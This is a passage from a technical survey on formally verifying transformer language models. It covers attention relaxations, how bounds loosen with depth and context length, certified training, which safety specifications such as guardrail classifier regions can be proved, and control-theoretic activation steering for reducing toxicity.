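If the second score in the worked row rises from 1 to 2, the left side is 0.089 and the right side is 0.224. The softmax is never steeper than 1/2, so we can halve the right side to 0.112. But this is still only one inequality for a whole row of weights, so a useful version would also need each weight's interval, written as $(a_j - a_j^{\mathrm{lo}})(a_j^{\mathrm{hi}} - a_j) \ge 0$, and the constraint that the weights sum to one.

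The rest of attention needs kinds of constraints that the original method does not include. In an ordinary network, the input of every activation function is linear in earlier neurons. In attention, the scores are products of queries and keys, and the output is a sum of products of weights and values. Both can be written as quadratic equations, and the second restores the relation between weights and values that covering drops. Ataei's moment relaxation is close to this program for a single head, but it uses the convex constraint $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ instead of the slope inequality.

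Size is the main obstacle to extending this to a whole model. For one attention layer of GPT-2 small and 20 tokens, the vector of unknowns would hold 15,360 token entries, 2,520 scores and 2,520 weights. The matrix of their products, with a row for the constant, would have about 208 million distinct entries. Ataei keeps the problem small enough to solve for one head because the head reads only a small part of each token vector, so the program can leave out the other directions without loss. This saves little for a whole block, because its twelve heads and MLP together can read every direction.

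## The effect of depth, context length and model size

Most of the accuracy results so far come from single heads or from networks with a few layers. In larger models, bounds become looser, so a proof can fail however long the verifier runs. The computation also grows, so a tight bound may be infeasible to compute even where a method for it exists.

### A sum of maxima

Near the original input, a block's response to a small change is a linear part plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of the radius. Methods such as CROWN bound the remainder one operation at a time and add up the maxima, although a single input rarely produces them all.

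Ataei proves that no choice of linear bounds avoids this loss. Suppose an operation contributes $t^2$, where $t$ depends linearly on the input change and lies between $-\omega$ and $\omega$. A straight line that stays above $t^2$ at both ends is at least $\omega^2$ at the midpoint, whatever its slope, although $t^2$ is zero there. The original input sits at the midpoint of every operation's interval, so all these errors add up at that one input. If operation $o$ has $t_o = g_o \cdot \delta$ and the input change $\delta$ has length at most $\rho$, then

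$$\text{separate bounds} \ge \rho^2 \sum_o \|g_o\|^2, \qquad \text{true maximum} = \rho^2\, \lambda_{\max}\Big(\sum_o g_o g_o^\top\Big)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The sum on the left equals the sum of all the eigenvalues of the matrix on the right. The two expressions agree when only one direction of change matters, and differ most when many directions matter equally.

The variance inside layer normalization is an extreme case. It is the average of $d$ squares, one for each entry of the token after subtracting the mean. When the token changes by a vector of length $\rho$, the quadratic part of the change in variance is at most $\rho^2/d$. But any single entry can change by almost $\rho$, so a verifier that bounds each square separately gets a bound of $(d-1)\rho^2/d$. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, this bound is 767 times the true maximum.

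An LPV proof would inherit this factor if it used such a bound to limit the normalization scales. Here the proof could use the exact formula instead, but most combinations of operations have no such formula.

### The excess in a GPT-2 block

Ataei measured the same effect on whole blocks of GPT-2 small. One token at the input of a block moves within a small ball, and the goal is to bound the second-order remainder of the input to a head in the next block, along the direction that affects that head's output. The test covered four pairs of neighboring blocks, all 12 heads in the second block of each pair, and relative radii of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002. It left out one pair at the largest radius, for a total of 132 cases.

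The theory predicts that a method that bounds one operation at a time should be loose by a median factor of 140 across the cases, with a range from 33 to 722. A factor of about 11 comes from the many directions that matter, as in the variance example. A further factor of about 14 arises because, when operations are bounded separately, positive and negative terms cannot cancel, and two multiplied quantities are treated as if they were largest at the same input. Most of the excess comes from the activation function in the MLP and the products of attention weights with values.

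CROWN's bound was loose, as predicted. In the 96 cases with the two smaller radii, it was 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum, which is even looser than the theory requires. The rank correlation between predicted and measured looseness was 0.98.

These factors apply only to the remainder, so the bound on the whole output is much less than 140 times too large, but they can still make a proof fail. If the remainder is 1% of the total change, overestimating it by a factor of 140 makes the bound on the total more than twice the actual change. At a small enough radius, the remainder is so small that the loose bound doesn't matter.

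### From block to block

The simplest way to bound a deep network's incremental gain is to multiply the bounds for its blocks. If every block has a bound of 2, the network's bound is $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ for 12 blocks and almost 17 million for 24. A block reaches a bound of 2 when its attention and MLP branches each have a gain of only 0.41, because each of the two residual additions multiplies the bound by $1 + 0.41$, and $1.41^2 \approx 2$.

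The true gain can be far smaller, because different blocks may stretch different directions. Let 12 layers alternate between the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each of the 12 layers has a gain of 2, so multiplying the gains gives 4,096. But each layer undoes the one before, so the output equals the input.

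The chain of matrices $P_k$ from control theory gives the correct answer of 1 here, because each $P_k$ records how much the later layers stretch every direction. This is an advantage of an LPV proof over multiplying norms, and CROWN's backward pass also keeps track of directions. When the attention patterns are uncertain, however, each $P_k$ has to allow for every possible pattern in the later layers, which loosens the bound. There appear to be no measurements of how quickly this looseness builds up in a trained transformer.

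Bound propagation also gets worse with depth, because its errors compound. The error of a plane that bounds a product is proportional to the product of the widths of the two factors' intervals. If both widths double from one block to the next, the error quadruples, which further widens the intervals in later blocks.

Certified radii shrink with depth, as Huang and colleagues found on Yelp reviews. This is weak evidence that the bounds get looser, because deeper models may simply be less robust. Comparing two verifiers on the same model is more informative. Liu and colleagues found that optimizing the planes helped far more on deep models than on one-layer ones. Even their simple rule for choosing planes, which made almost no difference on one-layer models trained on film reviews, raised the certified radius by up to 1.8 times on six-layer models. The fixed planes must therefore have certified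 much smaller radii than was possible on the deeper models.

### Longer inputs

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested how sequence length affects Vertex-Softmax on synthetic attention problems, with 600 trials for each length and a radius of 0.02. The table gives the average lower bound on the correct answer's lead and the average lead remaining under the strongest attack. The second average is calculated from their reported bounds and gaps.

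| Keys | Certified | Average lower bound | Average lead under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.0% | −0.202 | 0.254 | 0.456 |
| 8 | 5.3% | −0.337 | 0.161 | 0.497 |
| 16 | 0.7% | −0.428 | 0.093 | 0.521 |
| 32 | 0% | −0.466 | 0.066 | 0.532 |
| 64 | 0% | −0.509 | 0.031 | 0.541 |
| 128 | 0% | −0.532 | 0.011 | 0.543 |

No trial with 32 or more keys was certified. The synthetic problems became harder to certify mainly because the lead under attack shrank. It fell by 96% between 4 and 128 keys, while covering's gap grew by only 19%. The gap's slow growth fits Ataei's limit on it, which depends on the score intervals and the spread of the values but not directly on the number of tokens.

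Trained models can show the opposite trend. In the MNIST tests described earlier, Vertex-CROWN certified a larger share of images for the model that reads 49 small patches than for the one that reads 16 larger patches. The two models differ in more than length, since each of the 49 tokens covers fewer pixels, but the comparison shows that a longer input is not necessarily harder to verify.

Context length matters more when the added tokens can change. On the GPT-2 heads, where every token could change, both covering and the moment relaxation gave looser bounds as the heads attended to more tokens.

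### The size of an LPV proof

Nobody appears to have run a full LPV proof on a trained transformer, so its computing requirements can only be estimated by counting unknowns. For GPT-2 small with 20 tokens, the proof needs at least 12 Lyapunov matrices, each with the 118 million unknowns mentioned earlier if nothing restricts its form. A standard interior-point solver also works with a matrix that has a row and a column for every unknown. For a single Lyapunov matrix, the solver's matrix would have about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ entries and take up more than 100,000 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry.

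The number of conditions is worse. The vertex argument requires an inequality for every extreme attention pattern, in which each token puts all its attention on one token. In a causal model the first token has one choice, the second has two, and the twentieth has twenty. One head therefore has

$$1 \times 2 \times \cdots \times 20 = 20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$$

extreme patterns, and the 12 heads of a layer have more than $10^{220}$ combinations. Narrowing the attention weights to known intervals does not help with this count. It cuts corners off the polytope, which usually creates new ones.

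The MLPs are even harder to check. Each block has 61,440 activation ratios for 20 tokens, so the box of possible ratios has $2^{61{,}440}$ corners. A quadratic constraint from robust control, with a separate multiplier for each neuron, replaces the corners with 61,440 unknowns, but the resulting condition is stricter than checking every corner.

If only one word can change, the tokens before it never vary in a causal model, so the proof can treat them as constants. When the tenth of 20 words changes, 11 tokens vary and the matrix has about 36 million unknowns instead of 118 million. Unlike all the other ways of reducing the number of unknowns, this does not restrict the form of $P$.

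| Form of $P$ at one layer boundary | Unknowns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 117,972,480 | Nothing |
| A separate matrix for each token | 5,905,920 | Relations between tokens |
| One matrix shared by all tokens | 295,296 | Differences between tokens as well |
| A multiple of the identity | 1 | Differences between directions as well |

The relations between tokens can affect how tight a certificate is. Suppose one token changes by $u$ and another by $-u$, and a later head averages them, so the average stays the same. A certificate that measures each token separately records only the sizes of the changes, so it has to allow for both being $u$, which would move the average by $u$. The last entry in the table, a multiple of the identity, is an ordinary norm, and using it gives the 4,096 of the alternating layers again.

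Measuring the tokens separately also allows each row of an attention pattern to be checked on its own, which takes $1 + 2 + \cdots + 20 = 210$ conditions for one head instead of $20!$. But each row must still cover every combination of choices across the 12 heads, which leaves about $9 \times 10^{15}$ conditions per layer. Bounding each head separately and adding the bounds reduces this to 2,520. The resulting bound is looser because it ignores cancellation between heads, and the same kind of loss makes CROWN loose on GPT-2 blocks.

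A linear certificate avoids listing the patterns, because when the quantity to bound is linear in the attention weights, sorting the values finds the worst pattern, as in the methods for single heads. The vertex count grows so quickly only because a Lyapunov function is quadratic. A verifier that passes linear functions backward and covers the patterns of one layer at a time would be feasible, but Vertex-CROWN already does something close to this.

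### Measured computing times

The moment relaxation is a semidefinite program, and its solve time grows quickly with context length. With a varying query, Ataei's solver took a median of 22 seconds when the head read 5 tokens (query position 4), 115 seconds for 9 tokens (position 8) and 382 seconds for 13 tokens (position 12). Each time is for one head, one sentence and one specification, on four processor threads. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds at position 4.

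These times grow roughly with the cube of the number of tokens. If that continued, a head that reads 20 tokens would take about 23 minutes, and all 144 heads would take more than two days. A head that reads GPT-2's full 1,024 tokens would take about six years, but the computer would run out of memory first. This extrapolation rests on only three points, but it leaves little doubt that this version of the method cannot handle long texts.

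Leaving out the directions that a head does not read has already shortened these times. Only 192 of the 768 directions matter, so the matrix is about sixteen times smaller. Memory use also depends on how the problem is passed to the solver. On a single head with 9 tokens, one standard modeling tool turned every entry of the matrix into a separate constraint and used up 186 gigabytes, while the direct formulation stayed below 18.

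Ataei also proposes a sparser relaxation that links the query to one key at a time. For 13 tokens, it replaces one matrix of 2,510 rows with 13 matrices of at most 386 rows each. Its size grows only linearly with the length of the text. The same second-order limit on the gap holds, but it is unknown how much accuracy the sparser version loses in practice.

Bound propagation slows down with depth more than one might expect. Liu and colleagues report these average times in seconds for models trained on film reviews, using two GPUs.

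| Model | Fixed planes | Planes chosen by a rule | Optimized planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

With fixed planes, verification took about 190 times as long when the number of layers increased sixfold. Optimizing the planes multiplied the time by 65 to 97, a fairly similar factor across depths, because each optimization step takes about as long as a full run with fixed planes.

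### What verifiers have handled

The six-layer models in this table are among the larger transformers with published end-to-end certificates. They have a width of 512 and roughly 9 million weights in their blocks, compared with about 85 million in GPT-2 small. The certificates cover changes to only one word of the sentence, and the models' normalization omits the division by the standard deviation. Larger models may already have certificates, since Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that aims to verify large GPT models.

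The yearly competition VNN-COMP shows how transformers compare with other networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, followed by a newcomer, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

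α,β-CROWN won the main track of the 2026 competition, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). The vision transformer benchmark contained 6% of the problems but 37% of those α,β-CROWN failed to solve, with 77 left undecided. The benchmark's networks are tiny and have been in use since 2023.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The same competition includes a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than GPT-2 small has, and a benchmark of image generators, some containing vision transformers, with up to 68 million parameters. Only five input numbers vary in these generators, so a verifier can divide the input set into small pieces. In the vision transformer benchmark, 3,072 pixel values vary, which is too many for this approach.

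Faster algorithms might help, but exact verification is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. It is now less clear whether verification requires exponential time. Arguments that such problems do usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lower bounds for verification that depend on the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported.

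This does not yet give a faster verifier. A 3-SAT algorithm helps only if one can translate the network into a logic formula of reasonable size, and a subexponential running time can still be far too long.

### Training for certifiability

Another response to loose bounds is to train a network on which the verifier's bounds are tighter. The common method computes interval bounds for each training example and penalizes the network when the worst case within those bounds is a wrong answer. The network then learns weights that keep the intervals narrow.

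The 2026 competition includes a benchmark of six convolutional networks trained in this way, using a method that combines the interval penalty with training on attacks. The benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and Ladner and colleagues report the results.

| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
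|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified training works for these networks, since the verifier decides about 95% of all cases, but it also reduces accuracy. Raising the radius on CIFAR-10 from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers accuracy on unmodified images by more than 26 percentage points.

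The first two rows show the effect of size. The wider network is more accurate than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower. It may be no less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images for the wider network. If every undecided image were safe, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the standard one.

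There is much less evidence for transformers. One of the two networks in the vision transformer benchmark was trained with a small interval penalty, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 62%. The control-inspired methods described earlier also train for a bound. Marino and colleagues enforce a contraction condition, and Zubić and Scaramuzza reduce violations of an LMI without eliminating them. Ataei suggests a more targeted penalty on the constant that limits the moment relaxation's error on a head. This constant has an explicit formula in the head's weights, so training could keep it small. Nobody has yet reported how much this would reduce accuracy.

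With norm bounds, such training would have to limit each of the 24 attention and MLP branches in 12 blocks to a gain of at most about 0.1 to keep the product of the bounds below 10. A change in a branch's input could then change its output by at most a tenth as much. A method that tracks directions could allow much larger gains, so it matters whether the restricted forms of $P$ remain accurate in deep networks.

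## Which safety properties can be stated and proved

The usefulness of even a tight certificate depends on its admissible set and specification, both of which are hard to choose for language models. The table lists five kinds of specification, from narrowest to broadest.

| Specification | Input set | What a proof must bound | Does the set match text people can type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class label stays the same | Ball or box around one text's embeddings | The correct class's lead | Only if it contains the embeddings of other real words |
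| A head keeps doing the same thing | Ball around the tokens the head reads | The head's output along a direction, or its attention weights | Mostly not |
| A guardrail classifier flags a whole region | Region of vectors inside the network | The classifier's score | Unknown, because texts may reach only part of the region |
| Further text can't change the output | Every added text of up to a given length | The change in the model's scores for the next token | Yes |
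| The model never gives dangerous instructions | Every conversation | No agreed formula | Yes |

### Balls around a single text

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets every entry of every token's embedding change by up to a small radius. Radii of 0.001 to 0.002 were only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another, so a proof at these radii covers no other sentence that someone could type.

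They also tried the region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, where the corners are real texts but the points between them are not. Results on the balls were equally good for two attention heads in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Over the paraphrase regions, the main attention target was provably stable in 43 to 57% of cases for one head and 0 to 57% for the other. The paraphrase regions are more meaningful than the balls and showed a difference between the heads, but they were much harder to certify.

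Zhang and colleagues report end-to-end results for GPT-2 small, which is far larger than the six-layer classifiers described earlier. Beyond the first layer, however, their bound uses an estimate of the linearization error, which they obtain by measuring the error on sampled inputs and multiplying it by a safety factor of 2. Attacks on BERT-tiny and GPT-2 found no counterexample in 450 tests, which is strong testing but not proof. A provable version of the error bound exists, but on a small synthetic transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

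### What a head attends to

Ataei's certificates for GPT-2 bound an attention head's output along a chosen direction, while Zhang and colleagues certify the attention pattern. They prove, for example, that the same token always receives the most attention, or that a group of tokens always receives at least a given share of the attention.

As in covering, it helps to use the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The intervals alone would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second can't exceed 0.3, and the first weight is at least 0.2 larger than the second.

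They applied this kind of analysis to two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small that earlier research had labeled "duplicate-token heads" because they attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence. At a radius of 0.0005, they could prove that one head's main target was stable on all 60 prompts with a repeated name, but they could prove this for the other head on only one prompt. These first-layer proofs need no sampled error estimate. Failing to prove that a head's target is stable doesn't show that it changes, and the "Aunt Sally" experiments suggested that later heads can compensate when it does. A property of one head is therefore weak evidence about the model's answer.

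### A guardrail's verdict over a region

A guardrail classifier screens prompts or answers and flags harmful ones. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, argue that embedding balls have no clear meaning for text, so they define the input set inside the network instead. They trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, ran 10,000 toxic texts through each, and recorded each text's last hidden vector. They then drew a box around these vectors, rotating it to fit closely, and asked whether the classifier flags every point in the box.

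After the last hidden vector $x$, the classifier computes only a linear function $w \cdot x + b$ and a sigmoid, which turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. If entry $i$ of $x$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the smallest value of the linear function is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

This is exact and takes almost no time, but it leaves the whole transformer before the last vector out of the proof.

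Every classifier failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones, because some of the toxic texts used to build the regions had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below any of the thresholds. A box that contains such a text can't pass, so running the classifiers on the texts would have exposed the problem. A box can also fail when every text in it passes, because it may include a corner with no texts near it. With $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the points (1, 0) and (2, 3) give 2 and 1, but the corner (1, 3) of the box around them gives −1.

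Kezins and colleagues also fitted normal distributions to the vectors and computed the probability that the classifier flags a random draw. If the linear function has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ under one such distribution, and $\tau$ is the threshold for the score, this probability is

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu - \theta}{s}\Big), \qquad \theta = \log\frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These are statements about the fitted distributions, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random from them. They also don't follow the classifiers' accuracy on test texts, where GPT-2 was the worst of the three.

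Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its figure to 100%. Its reported precision implies that it then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts, up from 6. A classifier that flagged everything would meet this specification, so a useful guarantee would need a second specification for harmless text.

### Text that cannot change the output

Some proofs use an input set made of real text. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) calls a model "overwhelmed" by a fixed text if no further text of up to a given length can change the model's next token when the last token of the input is also fixed.

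Their test uses an upper bound $D$ on how much any possible next token's score can differ between two admissible inputs. If the top token leads by more than $2D$ on one admissible input, it stays ahead on every admissible input, because its own score can fall by at most $D$ and a rival's can rise by at most $D$.

Finding $D$ requires a bound on how much attention the added text can attract. If $s^{\mathrm{lo}}$ and $s^{\mathrm{hi}}$ are the limits on each attention score, its total share is at most

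$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{added}} e^{s_j^{\mathrm{hi}}}}{\sum_{i \in \text{fixed}} e^{s_i^{\mathrm{lo}}} + \sum_{j \in \text{added}} e^{s_j^{\mathrm{hi}}}}$$

This is the earlier interval for one attention weight, applied to a group of tokens. A long fixed text can limit a short addition to a small share of the attention. For example, if 400 fixed tokens have scores of at least 0 and 20 added tokens have scores of at most 1, the added tokens get at most 12% of the attention.

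The theorem allows any added text, but the experiments allow only reorderings of one passage, either a line from *Hamlet* or a sentence from Hemingway. In the paper's model, the order of the tokens doesn't affect the normalization, which makes the bound much tighter. There are still far too many orderings to test one by one. For a one-layer model trained on news articles, Stambler and colleagues found proofs for some fixed texts of up to 500 tokens. They could extend the method to deeper models using Lipschitz constants, but they consider the resulting bounds too loose to be useful.

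Such a proof often reveals a weakness. For example, a model that gives the same output for every ordering of some code can't detect whether the code defines a variable before using it. Stambler and colleagues also suggest using the method to prove that no prompt of a given length can make a model compute a certain function, such as whether a list contains an even number of ones.

### Exact claims about a list of prompts

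The input set can also be a list of texts fixed in advance. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified how part of a GPT-2-sized model selects a single or double quote to close a quotation. The list has 1,280 prompts, and the specification compares only the scores of the two quote marks.

To make this possible, Somani first changed the model by replacing softmax with sparsemax and GELU with a piecewise linear activation function. Further training allowed Somani to remove the normalization layers with little loss of quality. Somani then replaced the attention calculation in selected heads with a short program that uses only the tokens and their positions. Each of these heads has one known attention pattern for a given prompt, so freezing that pattern introduces no error.

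The verified circuit contains the embedding, the first MLP and one program head. It gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts, and each of its connections is necessary for half of them. The answer also survives small changes to the final vector before the output. If $m$ is the lead of the correct quote mark and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the output vectors of the two marks, changes of up to $\epsilon$ in every entry can't reverse the answer as long as

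$$m > \epsilon\, \|u_1 - u_2\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Every prompt tolerates an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.015. The whole verification took 67 seconds.

Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on the list would be enough to check its answers. The formal method adds the guarantee about continuous changes, but these occur after the attention layers, so the proof avoids the hard part of verifying a transformer. The proof also concerns the rebuilt circuit, which is not the model's only way of solving the task. Before the programs were inserted, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with the two selected heads removed.

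Searching for a small exact circuit in the model without rebuilding it was less successful. A quote circuit with 17 connections failed on one of 512 new prompts. For the similar task of choosing a closing bracket, the circuit that got all 512 right needed all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale, the object to be verified has to be built.

### Proofs of average accuracy

A proof can also bound how often a model is right over a distribution of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers without MLPs to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run the model on all of them. They aimed to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation by understanding how the model works.

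In these models, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. This makes the largest number the most likely output.

One proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the model is right on every such input built from the numbers in a longer list, it is also right on that list. The condition splits into one term per token, as it does for a single head with a fixed query, so the worst case repeats a single worst token.

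Even shorter proofs avoid checking all combinations of three numbers. They bound two parts of the calculation separately, although both depend on a shared number, so they lose accuracy in the same way as covering. A partial remedy is to average one part over the number the two parts don't share and add this average to the other part before bounding it. The table shows the average results for 151 trained models.

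| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Parts bounded separately, with averaging | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Parts bounded separately, without averaging | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. But it leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, and it doesn't identify which of those are real errors. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a model with high average accuracy can still fail on the few inputs that matter most.

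Gross and colleagues also found that small approximation errors can make a proof useless when nobody understands how they combine. The matrix that determines attention scores is a product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation of the product is accurate. But approximating each factor separately and assuming the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guarantees only trivial accuracy.

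They wrote these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a crosscoder, a network trained to describe a model's activations at many layers with one list of features. If $e_l$ bounds the error of this description at layer $l$ and $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, then

$$e_l \le K_l\, e_{l-1} + t_l$$

where $t_l$ is the error that arises when the features' description of one layer is used to predict the next. For whole models the resulting bounds are vacuous, though they are useful within a single MLP layer. One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron at once. Penalizing this during training helped considerably. In one layer of a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, the largest feature at each neuron then retained 63% of the performance of the full description, compared with 10% before.

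*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs currently work only on small models, and that the same limit applies to a related approach that uses neural network verifiers to find circuits with guarantees.

### Bounds for steering

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding vectors to its activations while it runs. Because this resembles controlling a machine, several groups have tried to get guarantees from control theory. Their methods are similar to the LPV approach, but their results concern the effect of an intervention rather than the safety of the original model.

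Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, treat layers as time steps and the last token's vector $z_k$ as the state:

$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the transformer block and $u_k$ is the steering vector. The difference between average activations on toxic and harmless text gives a direction $v_k$ at each layer, and $v_k \cdot z_k$ measures how strongly the toxicity feature is present. To reduce toxicity, the controller tries to bring this number to a target.

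They replace each block by its Jacobian $A_k$ at the average activation $\bar z_k$ for the desired kind of text. A standard method, the linear quadratic regulator, then computes matrices $G_k$ that balance the remaining deviation against the size of the intervention. Each layer uses the same $A_k$ for all prompts, so there is no scheduling variable. Unlike Golden's exact maps, the matrices $A_k$ account for changes in the attention weights, but they only approximate the model away from $\bar z_k$.

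The paper's main theorem bounds the deviation $\delta_k = z_k - \bar z_k$. It assumes that each block's linearization error is at most $\frac{1}{2} L_k \|\delta_k\|^2$ near $\bar z_k$. Let $\Psi_{k,j}$ be the product of the controlled matrices $A_i - G_i$ from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$, or the identity if $j = k$. Then

$$\|\delta_k\| \le \|\Psi_{k,1}\|\, \|\delta_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \|\Psi_{k,i+1}\| \Big( \|\varepsilon_i\| + \frac{L_i}{2} \|\delta_i\|^2 \Big)$$

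The term $\varepsilon_i$ is needed because the average of many runs is not a run of the model. If the controlled layers shrink deviations enough, earlier errors fade. A second version bounds the error in the feature's strength. It replaces $\|\Psi_{k,i+1}\|$ with $\|v_k^\top \Psi_{k,i+1}\|$, which ignores deviations that don't affect the feature.

With valid constants $L_i$, this would be a proof. Skifstad and colleagues estimate the constants from steered runs on random prompts, dividing twice the observed linearization error by $\|\delta_i\|^2$ and taking the largest result. A maximum over samples can't exceed the true maximum and may be far below it. They mention a statistical method that would overestimate the true constant with a stated probability, but their test uses the sample maximum. The resulting bound held in ten runs on Gemma 2 2B, which is evidence that it works on typical prompts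 but doesn't prove that it holds for every prompt.

A single attention weight shows how sampling can go wrong. With two tokens whose scores differ by $s$, the weight on the first is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which is 0.018 at $s = -4$. If no sample changes $s$ by more than 1, the estimated constant is at most 0.024. When $s$ increases by 4, the bound limits the weight to 0.277, but the true weight is 0.5.

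### How similar the Jacobians are

Using one matrix per layer makes sense only if the Jacobians for different prompts are similar. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers.

The measure ranges from 0 to 1. Let $U$ and $U'$ hold the main output directions of two Jacobians, and let $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ be diagonal matrices of the corresponding singular values. The similarity is

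$$\frac{\|(U\Sigma)^\top U'\Sigma'\|_*}{\|\Sigma\|_F\, \|\Sigma'\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

This compares the directions in which the Jacobians produce large outputs, but not the input directions that cause them. For example, the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

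have a similarity of 1, although the first maps (1, 0) to itself and the second maps it to zero. A matrix also has a similarity of 1 with its own negative. The measure can suggest that one controller will work for many prompts, but it can't replace a bound on the linearization error. Even as a suggestion, a value of 0.5 in the middle layers is modest.

### PID steering and barrier functions

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use a simpler controller that needs no Jacobians to compute its steering vectors. Let $r_k$ be the difference between the average activations on desired and undesired text at layer $k$. Their PID method (for proportional, integral and derivative) adds

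$$u_k = K_p r_k + K_i\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + K_d\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

The first term responds to the current difference, the second to differences that persist across layers, and the third to sudden changes. Nguyen and colleagues show that many earlier steering methods use only the first term and can leave a permanent error.

Their stability theorem assumes that no layer's average Jacobian stretches a vector by more than a factor $M$. Without the third term, the average error stays bounded if

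$$M\,|1 - K_p| + M K_i < 1$$

For $M = 4$ and $K_p = 0.8$, this requires $K_i$ below 0.05. A small enough third term preserves stability. But the theorem covers only the average error over prompts, which is zero if half the prompts have an error of 5 and the other half −5. Nguyen and colleagues suggest linear matrix inequalities as a better way to choose the three constants, but leave this to future work.

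Skifstad and colleagues compared both methods on prompts that can lead to toxic text. The table shows how often a classifier labeled the continuation toxic, and the text's perplexity, measured with another language model.

| Model | Toxic, no steering | Toxic, PID | Toxic, linear control | Perplexity, no steering | Perplexity, linear control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.18% | 8.95 | 12.26 |
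| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.12% | 6.74 | 8.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.12% | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72% | not tested | 0.22% | 8.61 | 8.83 |

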